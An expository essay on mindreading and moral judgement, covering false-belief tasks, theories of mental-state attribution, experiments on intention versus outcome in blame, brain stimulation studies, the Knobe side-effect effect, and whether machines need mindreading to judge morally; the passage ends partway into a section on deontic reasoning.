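# Mindreading in Moral Judgement and in Machines That Reason About Other Minds

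## What mindreading is and what it is said to be necessary for

Mindreading, which psychologists also call theory of mind or mentalizing, is the attribution of beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to people, including oneself, in order to predict, explain or evaluate what they do. Most of it is mundane. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an onlooker sees a woman searching through her purse and supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and believes it is in there. Social psychologists were already studying the ability in the 1940s. A much larger literature has developed since the late 1970s, and its first decades dealt with mindreading chiefly as a way of predicting behaviour. But people also read minds when they judge one another morally, and some researchers hold that human moral judgement requires it. If they are right, a machine may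 also need to read minds to make moral judgements or to understand the ones people make.

Suppose a woman leaves a party in another guest's coat, and the owner walks home cold. If the woman thought the coat was hers, she made a mistake and caused an accidental harm, one she neither expected nor intended. If she thought the owner had lent it to her, she believed she was borrowing it. If she knew whose it was and meant to keep it, she stole it. Someone who saw only her movements and their result could not tell these cases apart. Nor could they recognise an attempted harm, such as when a thief means to take another guest's coat but takes her own by mistake in the dark.

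Two complications will matter later. The thief foresees that the owner will be cold, but she does not intend it, since she would be just as pleased if the owner had a second coat. People may also tell a guest who made an honest mistake that she should have checked the label. That complaint appeals to an obligation to take care, and it is less clear how much of her mind they have to read to make it.

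The range of mental states that mindreading covers is open to dispute. Lavelle, in *Mindreading and Social Cognition*, notes that early research dealt almost entirely with states like believing that it is raining, whose content can be stated in a "that" clause, and paid little attention to emotions. This focus is too narrow for moral questions. Theriault and Young (2014) describe work that links moral responsibility to attributing agency, roughly the capacity to plan and act, and moral rights to attributing experience, the capacity to feel. Someone judging a theft who ignores the thief's plans and thinks only of the owner's misery is still attributing a mental state.

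People manage a good deal of social life without mindreading, which is the attribution of mental states. A pedestrian at a zebra crossing can expect the cars to stop because that is the rule. People can even exploit facts about minds without thinking about them. In one example from the discussion of *minimal theory of mind*, a thief named Hannah goes unseen because she steals only when nobody's eyes are in view. Her policy works because people whose eyes she cannot see usually cannot see her. She can follow it without any thoughts about seeing, whereas mindreading would require such thoughts.

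### The false-belief task

The standard test of mindreading grew out of an argument about a chimpanzee. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff reported on Sarah, who watched videos of a trainer facing a problem, such as a heater he could not light, and then chose among photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly in eleven of twelve trials with her favourite trainer and, as Lavelle recounts, in only two of eight with her least favourite. Premack and Woodruff concluded that she could read minds. Three philosophers replied that Sarah needed only to reason about things in the world, such as heaters and burning paper, not about how her trainers saw them.

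The same objection applies whenever the person has the facts right, because predictions from the facts differ from predictions from the person's beliefs only when those beliefs are false. For example, if I know that there is chocolate in a basket and see you looking for food, I may expect you to try the basket just because the food is there (Bloom and German, 2000).

In 1983, Hans Wimmer and Josef Perner published a story built around a mistaken belief. Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Children are asked where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. A typical four-year-old says the cupboard, while a typical three-year-old says the drawer, where the chocolate really is.

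Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found that children did reliably worse than chance up to about 41 months, which means the younger children were not guessing. Children reached 50% correct at 44 months and did reliably better than chance from 48 months. They were as bad at reporting their own earlier false beliefs as other people's. Wimmer and Perner's original test was harder than most of its successors. According to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, none of the three-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of two stories, while 57% of the children between four and six did, and 86% of those between six and nine. The age at which most children pass also varies by place. In *Preschoolers’ Development of Theory of Mind*, 7 of 28 Japanese four-year-olds passed, and 19 of 27 six-year-olds.

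Wellman and his co-authors tested the suggestion that three-year-olds fail the task merely because it is confusing. Telling children that someone moved the chocolate to trick Maxi helps, and would raise a group at 50% correct to about 66%. But it helps at every age, and none of the variations examined brought the youngest children above chance, so the researchers concluded that children's understanding of belief really changes in these years. Other researchers have pointed to 15-month-old infants, who seem to look at scenes as if they expected people to act on false beliefs. Sceptics answer that the infants may be following a rule about behaviour, such as "people look for things where they last saw them".

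Recent large studies have not strengthened the case for infant mindreading. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tracked where people looked while they waited for an agent to act. The 703 adults looked in different places depending on whether the agent knew something or not. The 521 toddlers did not show the predicted difference, even though knowledge and ignorance are simpler states than false belief. The team leaves open whether the toddlers lacked the understanding or the method failed to reveal it. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, are similarly cautious about what any infant's look can show. This dispute bears on any claim that small children are moral agents without mindreading, or that they are precocious mindreaders.

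Someone can pass the test without being a good mindreader. In *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) observe that Maxi might look in the new place if, for instance, he knew that his mother preferred to keep food there. Listeners agree on one answer because the story is told in a way that suggests it. Real situations rarely point so clearly to one answer, and background assumptions that work well for predicting behaviour may work less well for assigning blame. The guests wondering about the missing coat have to think up possible explanations for themselves before they can choose among them.

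### Theories of how people do it

According to theory theory, people mindread by applying knowledge of how mental states cause behaviour. The child knows that Maxi wants the chocolate, that he saw it go into the cupboard, that people tend to think things are still where they left them, and that they look where they think things are. She need not be able to state any of this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* describes one version in which children, like little scientists, make predictions and revise their theory when the predictions fail. On that account, a four-year-old passes because she has replaced her old theory with one in which beliefs can be false.

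Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed the main alternative, simulation theory, in 1986. On this theory, the mindreader imagines herself in Maxi's position, with his wants and his out-of-date information. She runs her own decision-making on these pretend inputs without acting on the result, and attributes the result to him. The theory is economical because she reuses the machinery behind her own choices and needs no separate store of knowledge about minds. However, it has difficulty explaining some errors. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols described experiments in which people systematically mispredict others, although nothing seems wrong with the pretend inputs and the two parties' decision-making is presumably alike. A faulty theory of minds would produce such errors, but a simulation should predict correctly in these cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an emerging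 consensus that people use both methods.

A module is a specialised mental system with its own resources and limited access to the rest of what the person knows. Alan Leslie proposed a module for mindreading, the Theory-of-Mind Mechanism, which he thinks matures in the second year of life. It takes in information about behaviour and produces descriptions with four parts: an agent, an attitude, the piece of reality that the attitude concerns, and the attitude's content. In Maxi's case, these would be Maxi, believes, the chocolate, and "it is in the cupboard". By default the mechanism assigns beliefs that match reality, so a further process has to suppress the default when the belief is false. Leslie thinks that three-year-olds have the concept of belief but fail false-belief tasks because this further process is immature.

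Leslie's mechanism is domain-specific, meaning that it handles only minds. A domain-general mechanism also handles other subjects, such as objects, time or hypothetical situations. This distinction is separate from the dispute between theory and simulation. A child could have knowledge that is only about minds and apply it with the same reasoning she uses to predict where a ball will roll. Perner holds that children pass false-belief tasks at four because they have come to understand representation in general, including pictures and words as well as beliefs. Much of the evidence for a specialised system comes from comparing how people reason about false beliefs with how they reason about out-of-date photographs.

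For someone building a mindreading machine, these are design choices. According to *The intentional stance as structure learning*, theory theory suggests a program that compares an observed action with the best plan for some goal, while simulation theory suggests a robot that reuses the models it uses to control its own movements. If domain-general mechanisms are enough, neither machine needs a special component for reasoning about minds.

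### Four claims about necessity

"Mindreading is necessary for morality" can express at least four claims, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

**Mature judgements of wrongness need mindreading.** A judgement of wrongness evaluates an act, and on this claim a competent adult cannot properly say whether it was wrong to take a coat without considering what the taker believed and intended. The obvious evidence for the claim is that adults put intention ahead of outcome, as Woo (2022) notes in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, in stories such as that of a child who recycles a classmate's bag without knowing that there is a cupcake inside. Adults who cannot read minds but still judge accidents and failed attempts as everyone else does would count against the claim. Communities that judge some acts by their results alone would seemingly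 also count against it, but this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a judge may read the agent's mind, work out that the harm was an accident, and then decide that this makes no difference. One could protect the claim by counting a judgement as mature only if it takes account of intentions, but that would make the claim true by definition, and no experiment would bear on it.

**Blame and punishment need mindreading.** An act can be wrong without the person who did it being blameworthy. For example, one can think that a woman should not have taken someone else's coat but that she is blameless because it was identical to her own. Evidence against the claim would be people who blame or punish in proportion to the damage without first forming a view of the agent's mental states. *Blaming Mindreaders* proposes that people ascribe moral responsibility by attributing desires, using a system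 that develops early, and judge whether an action was intentional by modelling beliefs, using a system that develops later. If that is right, a child who fails the Maxi false-belief task may still blame people, and this would not show that blame is possible without mindreading. A counterexample would also have to rule out the attribution of desires, which children master before false belief.

**Moral behaviour needs mindreading.** Moral behaviour is acting on a moral motive, as when someone helps a person in distress, whether or not the helper can make moral judgements. A small child or an animal that helped out of concern, but could not attribute mental states, would refute this claim. It is hard to establish either that the helper acted out of concern or that it could not attribute mental states. Lavelle remarks that a parent may have learned that a certain toy quiets the baby without working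 out what the baby wants. Help of that kind doesn't require mindreading, but it may also lack a moral motive. Counterexamples will be very scarce if recognising distress counts as mindreading, but there may be plenty if only attributing beliefs counts. Young and Waytz (2013) give mindreading another role in moral life, in working out who might help or hurt us and whom to trust. This role makes mindreading very useful to a moral agent but doesn't show that it is necessary.

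**A machine needs mindreading, either to judge or to deal with people who judge.** This claim does not depend on the others. Even if people need mindreading to judge, a machine might reach the same verdicts without it. And even if people could judge without it, a machine that works among people who read minds may need to do so too. Evidence that judging does not require mindreading would be a system that judges accidents and failed attempts correctly, including unfamiliar ones, and can be shown to do so without representing what the agent believed or intended. Correct answers alone would not be enough, because the system might be representing those states internally. The test cases also matter, because a story that states outright what the agent believed requires the machine to use that belief but not to infer it.

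A machine that treated people properly by following fixed rules would be evidence that dealing with people doesn't require mindreading. A cloakroom machine that returns coats by ticket number treats most guests properly without any information about their minds. But it is inadequate when a guest presents the wrong ticket and somebody has to decide whether she is confused or dishonest. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues more generally that an ethical-reasoning system is only as good as its input, so a robot that is to behave ethically must also correctly infer what its human collaborators believe and intend.

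Paul Bello, a researcher at the US Office of Naval Research, and Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Ontario, have argued for building mindreading into computational models. In *Introspection and Mindreading as Mental Simulation* (2010), they sketched a computational account that connects mindreading with introspection. Two years later they invited papers for a special issue of the journal *Cognitive Systems Research*. Their call for papers (the Logic List's *CfP special issue of 'Cognitive Systems' on Computational Models of Mindreading*) described mindreading as a "fundamental enabler" of language understanding, plan recognition, cooperation, competition and moral cognition. From this they inferred that a more complete theory of the human mind requires detailed models of how people attribute mental states.

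That claim is about explaining people, and something can enable an outcome without being necessary for it. Extending the claim to moral machines requires further argument, which Bello and the logician Selmer Bringsjord gave elsewhere.

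## The poisoned coffee experiments on belief and outcome

If mature judgements of wrongness need mindreading, people's verdicts should change when an agent's beliefs change, even if the outcome stays the same. Psychologists test this with short stories. Young and Waytz retell one in which a woman named Grace is touring a chemical factory with a co-worker and pours coffee for them both. She spoons some powder from a nearby container into the co-worker's cup. In one version, the powder is sugar but the label reads "toxic", so Grace thinks she is poisoning her co-worker, who drinks the coffee and is fine. In another, the powder is poison but the label reads "sugar", so Grace thinks she is sweetening the coffee, but the co-worker drinks it and dies.

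Two more versions, in which the label is accurate, complete the design.

| | The powder is sugar and the co-worker is fine | The powder is poison and the co-worker dies |
|---|---|---|
| Grace believes it is sugar | Neutral act: Grace expects no harm and causes none | Accidental harm: people mostly excuse Grace but still blame her a little |
| Grace believes it is poison | Attempted harm: people judge this worse than the accident | Intended harm: belief and outcome both count against Grace |

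The design works like the false-belief task. A judge who looks only at the outcome and a judge who looks only at Grace's belief will disagree only when the label is wrong. Similarly, children who predict from Maxi's belief give a different answer from those who predict from the facts once the chocolate has been moved. Young and Waytz report that, across studies with stories like these, participants almost universally judge the attempted harm to be morally worse than the accidental one, even though only the accident kills anyone.

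The outcome still has some influence. Someone who means well and kills a person by accident is usually judged more harshly than someone who means well and kills nobody, an asymmetry philosophers call "moral luck". Young (2011) points out that the unlucky Grace both causes a death and has a false belief, while the lucky Grace does neither, so people might be blaming the unlucky one for either. In a study by Young, Nichols and Saxe, participants thought Grace's false belief was less reasonable when it led to a bad outcome than when it did not, and blamed her more for that reason. This suggests that some of the apparent effect of the outcome comes from what people think about her state of mind.

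### What the brain scans found

In *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) scanned the brains of people judging stories with this design. They focused on the right temporoparietal junction (RTPJ), a region above and behind the right ear that responds strongly when people think about others' beliefs. It was more active than at baseline in all four cases, and most active for attempted harm. The effect of Grace's belief on the region's response therefore depended on the outcome.

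This makes sense if the region handles beliefs. Participants could condemn Grace for the intended murder because someone died or because she believed she would cause harm, but in the failed attempt they could condemn her only for her belief. But the scans can't show that the verdict depended on the activity. Participants might have thought hard about Grace's belief after deciding to condemn her, perhaps to justify the decision.

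Young and Saxe (2008) then separated two steps, taking in an agent's belief and combining it with the outcome to reach a verdict. Later research has linked the RTPJ to both. Differences between people also fit this account. Young and Waytz report that participants whose RTPJ responded more strongly during moral judgement assigned less blame for accidents, presumably because they had a firmer grasp of the agent's innocent belief. This too is a correlation, so it doesn't show whether the stronger response makes people more forgiving.

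### Disrupting the region

To find out whether the RTPJ affects the verdict, researchers have to change its activity. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) did this with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head briefly disturbs activity in the brain tissue beneath it. They used a scanner to find the RTPJ in each participant, then stimulated either that region or a control site and compared the judgements that followed.

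Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation* reports that eight people received stimulation before reading the stories in the first experiment, and twelve received it while making their judgements in the second. Participants rated each act from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible). In one story, which MIT News describes, a man lets his girlfriend walk across a bridge he knows is unsafe, and she crosses unharmed. Stimulating the RTPJ rather than the control site made people rate failed attempts like this as less forbidden. Young told Live Science that they also judged accidents more harshly, but the published abstract presents attempted harm as the striking case.

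The team tested whether the RTPJ is "necessary for making moral judgments", and the results fall well short of showing that it is. Participants still made moral judgements, but their ratings shifted in the direction one would expect if beliefs had come to count for less. With eight people in one experiment and twelve in the other, the experiments can give only an imprecise estimate of the size of that shift, and very small samples tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Having each person rate several stories reduces the noise in that person's scores, but it doesn't make such a small sample more representative of other people.

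Still, this is better evidence than the scans provide, because the researchers intervened and the verdicts changed. It supports the modest conclusion that activity in or near the RTPJ helps determine how much an agent's beliefs count. It doesn't show what people would do without any mindreading at all, since the disruption was temporary and probably partial. (Whether the RTPJ deals only with minds is a separate dispute.)

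Later researchers have mostly tried to change the same judgements with direct current, a weaker method that passes a small current between two electrodes on the scalp. The anode is usually thought to make the tissue under it more excitable and the cathode less so. *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction* describes one such study. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* reports that people in this study blamed attempted harms less when the cathode was on the right and the anode on the left, and blamed successful harms more when the arrangement was reversed. The first result resembles the TMS finding, but the current reached both sides of the head at once, so we can't tell which side was responsible.

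*Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* counts only three earlier stimulation studies of accidental and attempted harm, and describes their findings as not entirely consistent. Some studies shifted judgements of attempted harm and others judgements of accidental harm. This disagreement is important because a region that supplies beliefs to moral judgement should presumably matter in both cases. *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation* (2026) combines TMS with recordings of the brain's electrical activity to trace how the RTPJ interacts with other regions while people evaluate harm. It does not address whether the 2010 effect holds up in a larger sample.

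### Wrongness, blame and punishment

So far "judgement" has covered several kinds of verdict, and an action's outcome affects some more than others. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two friends, Hal and Peter, who get drunk watching football and drive home on icy roads. Both lose control of their cars. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits and kills a girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter would face between two and a half and fifteen years in prison. Most people would find it hard to say that Peter behaved more wrongly than Hal, yet punishing them equally also seems unacceptable.

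In his first three experiments, Cushman measured the difference with 1,120 volunteers on a website. Each read eight short stories. In one, Jenny is in a sculpture class, about to weld a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either thinks the heat will burn her partner's hand or thinks it won't, and she either wants to burn her partner or only wants to weld the metal. The metal then either burns her partner or does no harm, because the partner happens to let go. Different groups of participants answered different questions about the same stories. The table shows how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained.

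| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The outcome hardly affects judgements of wrongness and permissibility, but it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in judgements of blame and punishment. Belief and desire together explain about three times as much of that variation as the outcome does. These percentages depend on the stories, so I would not read them as fixed weights that people use when they judge. Stories with less clear-cut beliefs or greater differences between the outcomes might well have produced different figures.

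Belief also counts for more than desire. In Cushman's example, I do something wrong if I serve a guest a cake that I believe is poisoned, even if I have no wish to hurt her, but not if I merely hope it is poisoned without believing it. Foreseeing harm without intending it seems to be enough for severe condemnation. Cushman warns, though, that readers may have inferred one state from the other. If they learn that Jenny expects to burn her partner by welding and welds anyway, they may doubt that she has no wish to hurt him.

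Desires can affect moral judgement even when they make no difference to what happens. Young and Waytz describe an experiment in which hijackers order a man named Bill to shoot his friend Frank, and threaten to kill Bill, Frank and the other passengers if he refuses. Bill has just learned that Frank is having an affair with his wife. In one version Bill wants Frank dead, and in the other he has forgiven Frank and is horrified by the order. He shoots Frank in both. When Bill wanted to kill Frank, participants thought the killing was more wrong and held Bill more responsible.

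Cushman's results help explain why two groups of researchers had disagreed for decades. Developmental psychologists in the tradition of Jean Piaget usually asked whether somebody had behaved badly or naughtily, and concluded that adults care mostly about intentions. Attribution theorists, who study how people explain behaviour, usually asked about blame and punishment. They concluded that adults first look for whoever caused the harm and only then consider that person's intentions. On Cushman's account, each group was roughly right about the question it asked.

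### Cushman's two-process model

Cushman proposes that two processes evaluate an agent independently. One works back from a harmful outcome to the person who caused it, and the other works from an action to the mental states behind it. Judgements of wrongness and permissibility come from the second process, while judgements of blame and punishment draw on both, and the two compete when their evaluations differ. On the rival view, people first combine what they know about causes and intentions, then make a single evaluation.

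In the model, the co-worker's death in Grace's accident triggers the causal process, which traces the death to the powder and the powder to Grace, and so counts against her. The mental-state process starts with Grace spooning powder into a cup. She believed it was sugar and wanted to sweeten a drink, so this process gives no reason to condemn her. A participant asked how wrong her action was relies on the mental-state process and answers "hardly at all". A participant asked how much blame she deserves also uses the causal process, and settles on a small amount. In the failed poisoning, there is no death to trace, so Grace's belief that she was serving poison largely decides both answers.

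If the two processes conflict over accidents, there should be some sign of it. Cushman points to the 2007 brain scans, in which Young and colleagues found signs of mental conflict for accidental harm and for none of the other cases.

His own further experiments tested for competition more directly. In the third, the partner always got hurt, but in half of the stories Jenny wasn't the cause, because the partner let go of her piece of metal and was burned by another hot piece she picked up. People blamed and punished the agent less when the harm came about in some other way than when there was no harm at all, although an agent who meant to cause harm had tried just as hard and failed just as completely in both cases. Whether the agent had caused the harm now explained 56% of the variation in blame. Wrongness ratings also dropped slightly, but they still depended mainly on belief and desire.

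Cushman calls this "blame blocking". People who see a harm look for its cause, and finding one other than the agent can stop them from considering what the agent was trying to do. His fourth experiment was a harder test of this idea. A runner named Brown sprinkles poppy seeds on the salad of his rival, Smith, certain that Smith is fatally allergic to them. Brown is wrong, and the seeds have no effect. Smith is fine in one version of the story, but in the other he dies from hazelnuts that were already in the salad. Among the first 400 participants, 34.5% of those who read that Smith died gave Brown no prison time, compared with 19.5% of those who read that he lived. In a second sample of 200, the figures were 45% and 16%. Among participants who did send Brown to prison, the sentences were about the same in both versions.

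I find the result striking, but it rests on one pair of stories, as Cushman acknowledges. The published version of the hazelnut story also mistakenly names Brown, not Smith, as the man with the allergy. If participants saw that wording, some may have been confused about what killed Smith.

A more serious challenge is that outcomes could affect blame by changing what people think about the agent's mind, as when they decide that Grace's belief was unreasonable. Kneer and Machery (2019) found that people infer more carelessness when the harm is severe (reviewed in Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, *Mental states*, 2026). But people also imposed harsher penalties for severe harm after the researchers had controlled for perceived carelessness. So perceived carelessness explains part of the effect of outcomes, and something more direct seems to explain the rest, at least for punishment. Kupfer and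 colleagues add that if bad outcomes simply made the agent's mind look worse, wrongness ratings should rise along with blame, but they barely do. This isn't decisive, since people might think that carelessness makes an agent blameworthy without making the act much more wrong.

How outcomes affect blame matters for the claim that blame and punishment need mindreading. If Cushman is right, part of our blame comes from a process that doesn't depend on what we think the agent's mental states were. If outcomes affect blame only through judgements of carelessness, people may be mindreading even when they seem to be responding only to the harm. On the current evidence, both processes probably contribute.

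### Having the information and using it

Experiments on cognitive load strain the two processes by giving people a second demanding task, such as keeping a list of numbers in mind, while they judge. Buon and colleagues in 2013, and Martin and colleagues in 2021, found that adults under load take less account of the intentions behind harmful actions. According to Kupfer and colleagues, distracted participants can still say whether a harm was intentional or accidental, but they judge accidental harm more harshly.

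They have the information but give it less weight. Martin and colleagues also found that load affects judgements of accidental harm but not of attempted harm. If load made people worse at working out or remembering what Grace believed, they should also judge her more leniently when she tries to poison someone and fails, because her belief is the only thing that counts against her. Load seems instead to weaken the ability to set aside a reaction to the death in light of her innocent belief. Judging a failed poisoning doesn't require this, since there is no death to react to.

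This is nearly the reverse of the TMS result, where the clearest change was in attempted harm. The stimulation studies are too small and inconsistent to conclude with much confidence that stimulating the RTPJ weakens the information about belief while load weakens the ability to act on it.

Buon, Seara-Cardoso and Viding (2016), in *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, propose a model that would make sense of the load findings. They suggest that judgements of simple harmful acts depend on interactions between emotional arousal, mindreading and the capacity to inhibit a response. A problem with any of the three could then lead someone to give an unusual verdict on Grace.

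Young and Waytz report that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, judge attempted harms to be more permissible than other people do, and even more permissible than accidents. They suggest that the patients understand what the agent intended, but that an intention, being abstract, doesn't provoke the normal emotional response in them, so an attempted murder that harms no one seems acceptable. Psychopaths, by contrast, are unusually lenient about accidents, apparently because the harm doesn't upset them and they go by the stated innocent intention. A test that presented only accidents might therefore score them as excellent mindreaders.

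Healthy, undistracted adults also weigh the same information differently. Kupfer and colleagues cite an American study by Monroe and Malle in which strong political partisans learned that somebody had done wrong by accident or for a good reason. This reduced their blame less when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. Better reasoners and more deliberative people tend to be more forgiving of accidents. They may be quicker to spot an innocent intention or better at combining it with a bad outcome, but we can't tell which from the correlation alone. The same question arises about autistic adults who pass false-belief tasks but judge accidents severely.

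To judge as people do, a machine needs to record that Grace believed the powder was sugar and also decide how much that belief should count. The human data contain no single weight for it to copy, because the weight varies with whether the question is about wrongness or punishment and with who is judging whom. A designer would presumably want to leave out some of this variation, such as the partisans' bias.

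Participants in these experiments also don't have to infer what the agent believed, because the stories state it. Kupfer and colleagues suspect that intentions have even less influence outside the laboratory, where the cues are subtle and interpreting them takes effort. Because every participant has read what the agent believed, harsh verdicts on accidents in these stories can't show that people blame without mindreading. A distracted adult who blames Grace heavily for her co-worker's death still knows that it was an accident. Researchers would need to find people who blame Grace without having formed any view of what she believed.

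## The chairman experiment and the place of obligations

The poisoned coffee stories suggest that people first work out what was in Grace's mind and then judge her. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, found a case that doesn't fit this order. People's answers about whether someone did a thing intentionally depend partly on whether the thing was good or bad, even though the question seems to be about the person's mind.

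Knobe approached 78 people in a Manhattan park and gave each of them one of two stories. In the harm story, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will raise the company's profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as he can make. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The help story is the same except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care at all about helping it. Of the people who read the harm story, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the help story said he had helped it intentionally.

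To test whether the result depended on people's ideas about companies and pollution, Knobe ran a military scenario with 42 other people. A lieutenant sends a squad to the top of a hill, caring only about capturing it. In the harm version, he knows the order will move the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and some of them die. In the help version, he knows it will move them out of the line of fire, and they survive. Most people said he intentionally put the soldiers in danger in the harm version, but most said he did not intentionally rescue them in the help version. Across both experiments, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad and 1.4 out of 6 for praise when it was good.

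### How well the result has held up

Two much larger studies have found the same asymmetry. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 psychology experiments, usually with several thousand participants each. Several of the original effects shrank to almost nothing, but the chairman effect was somewhat larger than in the original park study. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) presented slightly shortened stories to a random sample of people in German households and found a wider gap than nearly all earlier studies.

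| Study | Participants | Harm was intentional | Help was intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe, chairman | 78 | 82% | 23% |
| Knobe, lieutenant | 42 | 77% | 30% |
| Klein and colleagues, chairman | 7,982 | 5.34 on a 7-point scale | 2.17 on a 7-point scale |
| Schmidt-Petri and colleagues, chairman | 2,295 | 90.5% | 7.5% |

At least one failure to replicate the asymmetry has been reported. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh wrote sixteen new stories, gave each to 26 Iranian students, and found the asymmetry in none of them. The groups were small, but 26 people on each side would usually be enough to show a gap as wide as Knobe's. Both the stories and the population were new, so either could explain the result.

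In the German data, first-generation immigrants were about ten percentage points less likely than natives to call the harm intentional, and about eleven points more likely to call the help intentional. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues suggest that moral norms or language skills might explain these differences. They also conclude that there is almost certainly no single true explanation of the effect, since some people don't show it and its strength varies. That conclusion seems premature, because the answers would vary in much the same way if everyone used the same mental process but some people cared less about the environment.

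### Does the verdict come before the mindreading?

In both stories, the chairman expects the side effect, is indifferent to it, and wants the profit. If people decided what he did intentionally from these mental states alone, and judged him only afterwards, they should give the same answer to both stories. Instead, the badness of the harm seems to affect a step that ought to come before any moral judgement.

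The finding concerns the word "intentionally", which is looser than "intention". If intending an effect means being committed to bringing it about, the chairman intends neither the harm nor the help. Voiklis and Malle, in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, cite evidence that ordinary people can distinguish breaking a norm knowingly from breaking it intentionally or purposefully. Participants who have to answer yes or no may therefore say "intentionally" when they mean "knowingly". But this can't be the whole explanation, because the chairman also helps the environment knowingly, and hardly anyone in Germany said he did so intentionally.

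Knobe's own explanation, which he later developed with Dean Pettit, is that moral judgement is part of how people apply the concept of intentional action. In their account, attitudes lie on a scale from strongly opposed to strongly in favour, and people expect a decent chairman to be somewhat opposed to harming the environment and somewhat in favour of helping it. The chairman is indifferent in both stories, which puts him in the middle of the scale. People count the harm as intentional because he is more favourable to it than he should be, and they don't count the help as intentional because he is less favourable to it than he should be.

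This fits the size of the effect and explains why the asymmetry survives even though the chairman announces his indifference. It also suggests that there should be similar asymmetries in other judgements about minds. James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter found one when they used the chairman stories to test whether people say that he *knew* what the programme would do. Kirfel and Phillips (2022) contrast explanations tailored to one kind of judgement with general explanations of why norms affect so many of them. An explanation that works only for the word "intentionally" will have trouble explaining the asymmetry in judgements about knowledge.

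If disapproval makes side effects seem more intentional, researchers might detect people's unspoken disapproval by asking them about intentions, but this method failed in a larger test. Inbar and colleagues reported in 2009 that 44 participants thought a director acted more intentionally when he encouraged gay kissing than when he encouraged kissing in general, especially if the participants were easily disgusted. With 7,117 participants, Klein and colleagues found almost identical ratings for the two cases, 3.48 and 3.51 out of 7. Perhaps too few of these participants disapproved for the method to work, in which case the failure doesn't count against Knobe's explanation.

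Others think that blame distorts the attribution, because people want to condemn the chairman and calling the harm intentional would justify it. The usual support for this view is Mark Alicke's research on a speeding driver. As Kupfer and colleagues describe it, people attributed worse mental states, such as recklessness or selfishness, to a driver who caused an accident while hurrying home to hide cocaine than to one who caused the same accident while hurrying to hide an anniversary gift. But someone who keeps cocaine at home might be more reckless than someone who buys anniversary presents, so the participants may have been drawing a reasonable conclusion, not just expressing disapproval.

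Knobe found that people who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the side effect intentional. The distortion account predicts this correlation, but it would also arise if people blamed the chairman more because they thought he acted intentionally. Two findings in the German data are hard for the account to explain. Managers showed a stronger asmmetry than other people when asked what was intentional, yet they blamed and praised the chairman about as much as everyone else did. And the 110 people who denied that he harmed the environment intentionally still gave him 3.7 for blame on a scale from 1 to 6, so they evidently felt able to blame him without changing their view of what he did intentionally.

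The remaining explanation is that breaking a known norm reveals more about a person than complying with one. The vice-president's warning gives the chairman a reason to stop, so going ahead shows that he is willing to damage the environment for money. In the help story he has no such reason, so his decision shows only that he likes profit. According to Kirfel and Phillips, Edouard Machery explains the asymmetry in a related way, by the agent's trade-off between costs and benefits. A commuter who takes a toll road to save time pays the toll intentionally, even if she doesn't care about the money, because she has to pay it to get what she wants. But she doesn't intentionally enjoy the view from the bridge if it just happens to be there. On Machery's account, the environmental harm is like the toll because the chairman accepts it to get the profit.

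If this is right, readers see a slightly different mind in each story, and the simple order partly survives. People do read the chairman's mind before they blame him, but they use a norm to read it. But the chairman states his attitude outright in both stories, which leaves readers little to infer. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't distinguish between the explanations, because it recorded people's answers and not how they reached them. A better test would use an agent who has never heard of the norm he breaks, or who sincerely rejects it. Readers could still disapprove of what he did, but they could infer much less about him from his choice.

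Much of the puzzle comes from using "moral judgement" for several things. Voiklis and Malle distinguish judging an event bad from judging an action wrong or blaming a person. People can see that pollution is bad before they know anything about the chairman. So a judgement of badness may well come before mindreading, even if blame comes after it. Of the three accounts, only the distortion account requires blame to come before mindreading.

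### Obligations as something people attribute

All these explanations assume that people bring norms to the chairman's story. Research on mindreading had mostly left norms out, and Wellman and Miller (2008) argue in *Including Deontic Reasoning as Fundamental to Theory of Mind* that this was a mistake. Deontic reasoning is reasoning about what people must, may or must not do. The standard framework explains behaviour by what a person wants and how she believes she can get it. Wellman and Miller object that this makes all behaviour look self-directed. People also do things because they have to, and refrain from things because they aren't allowed to.

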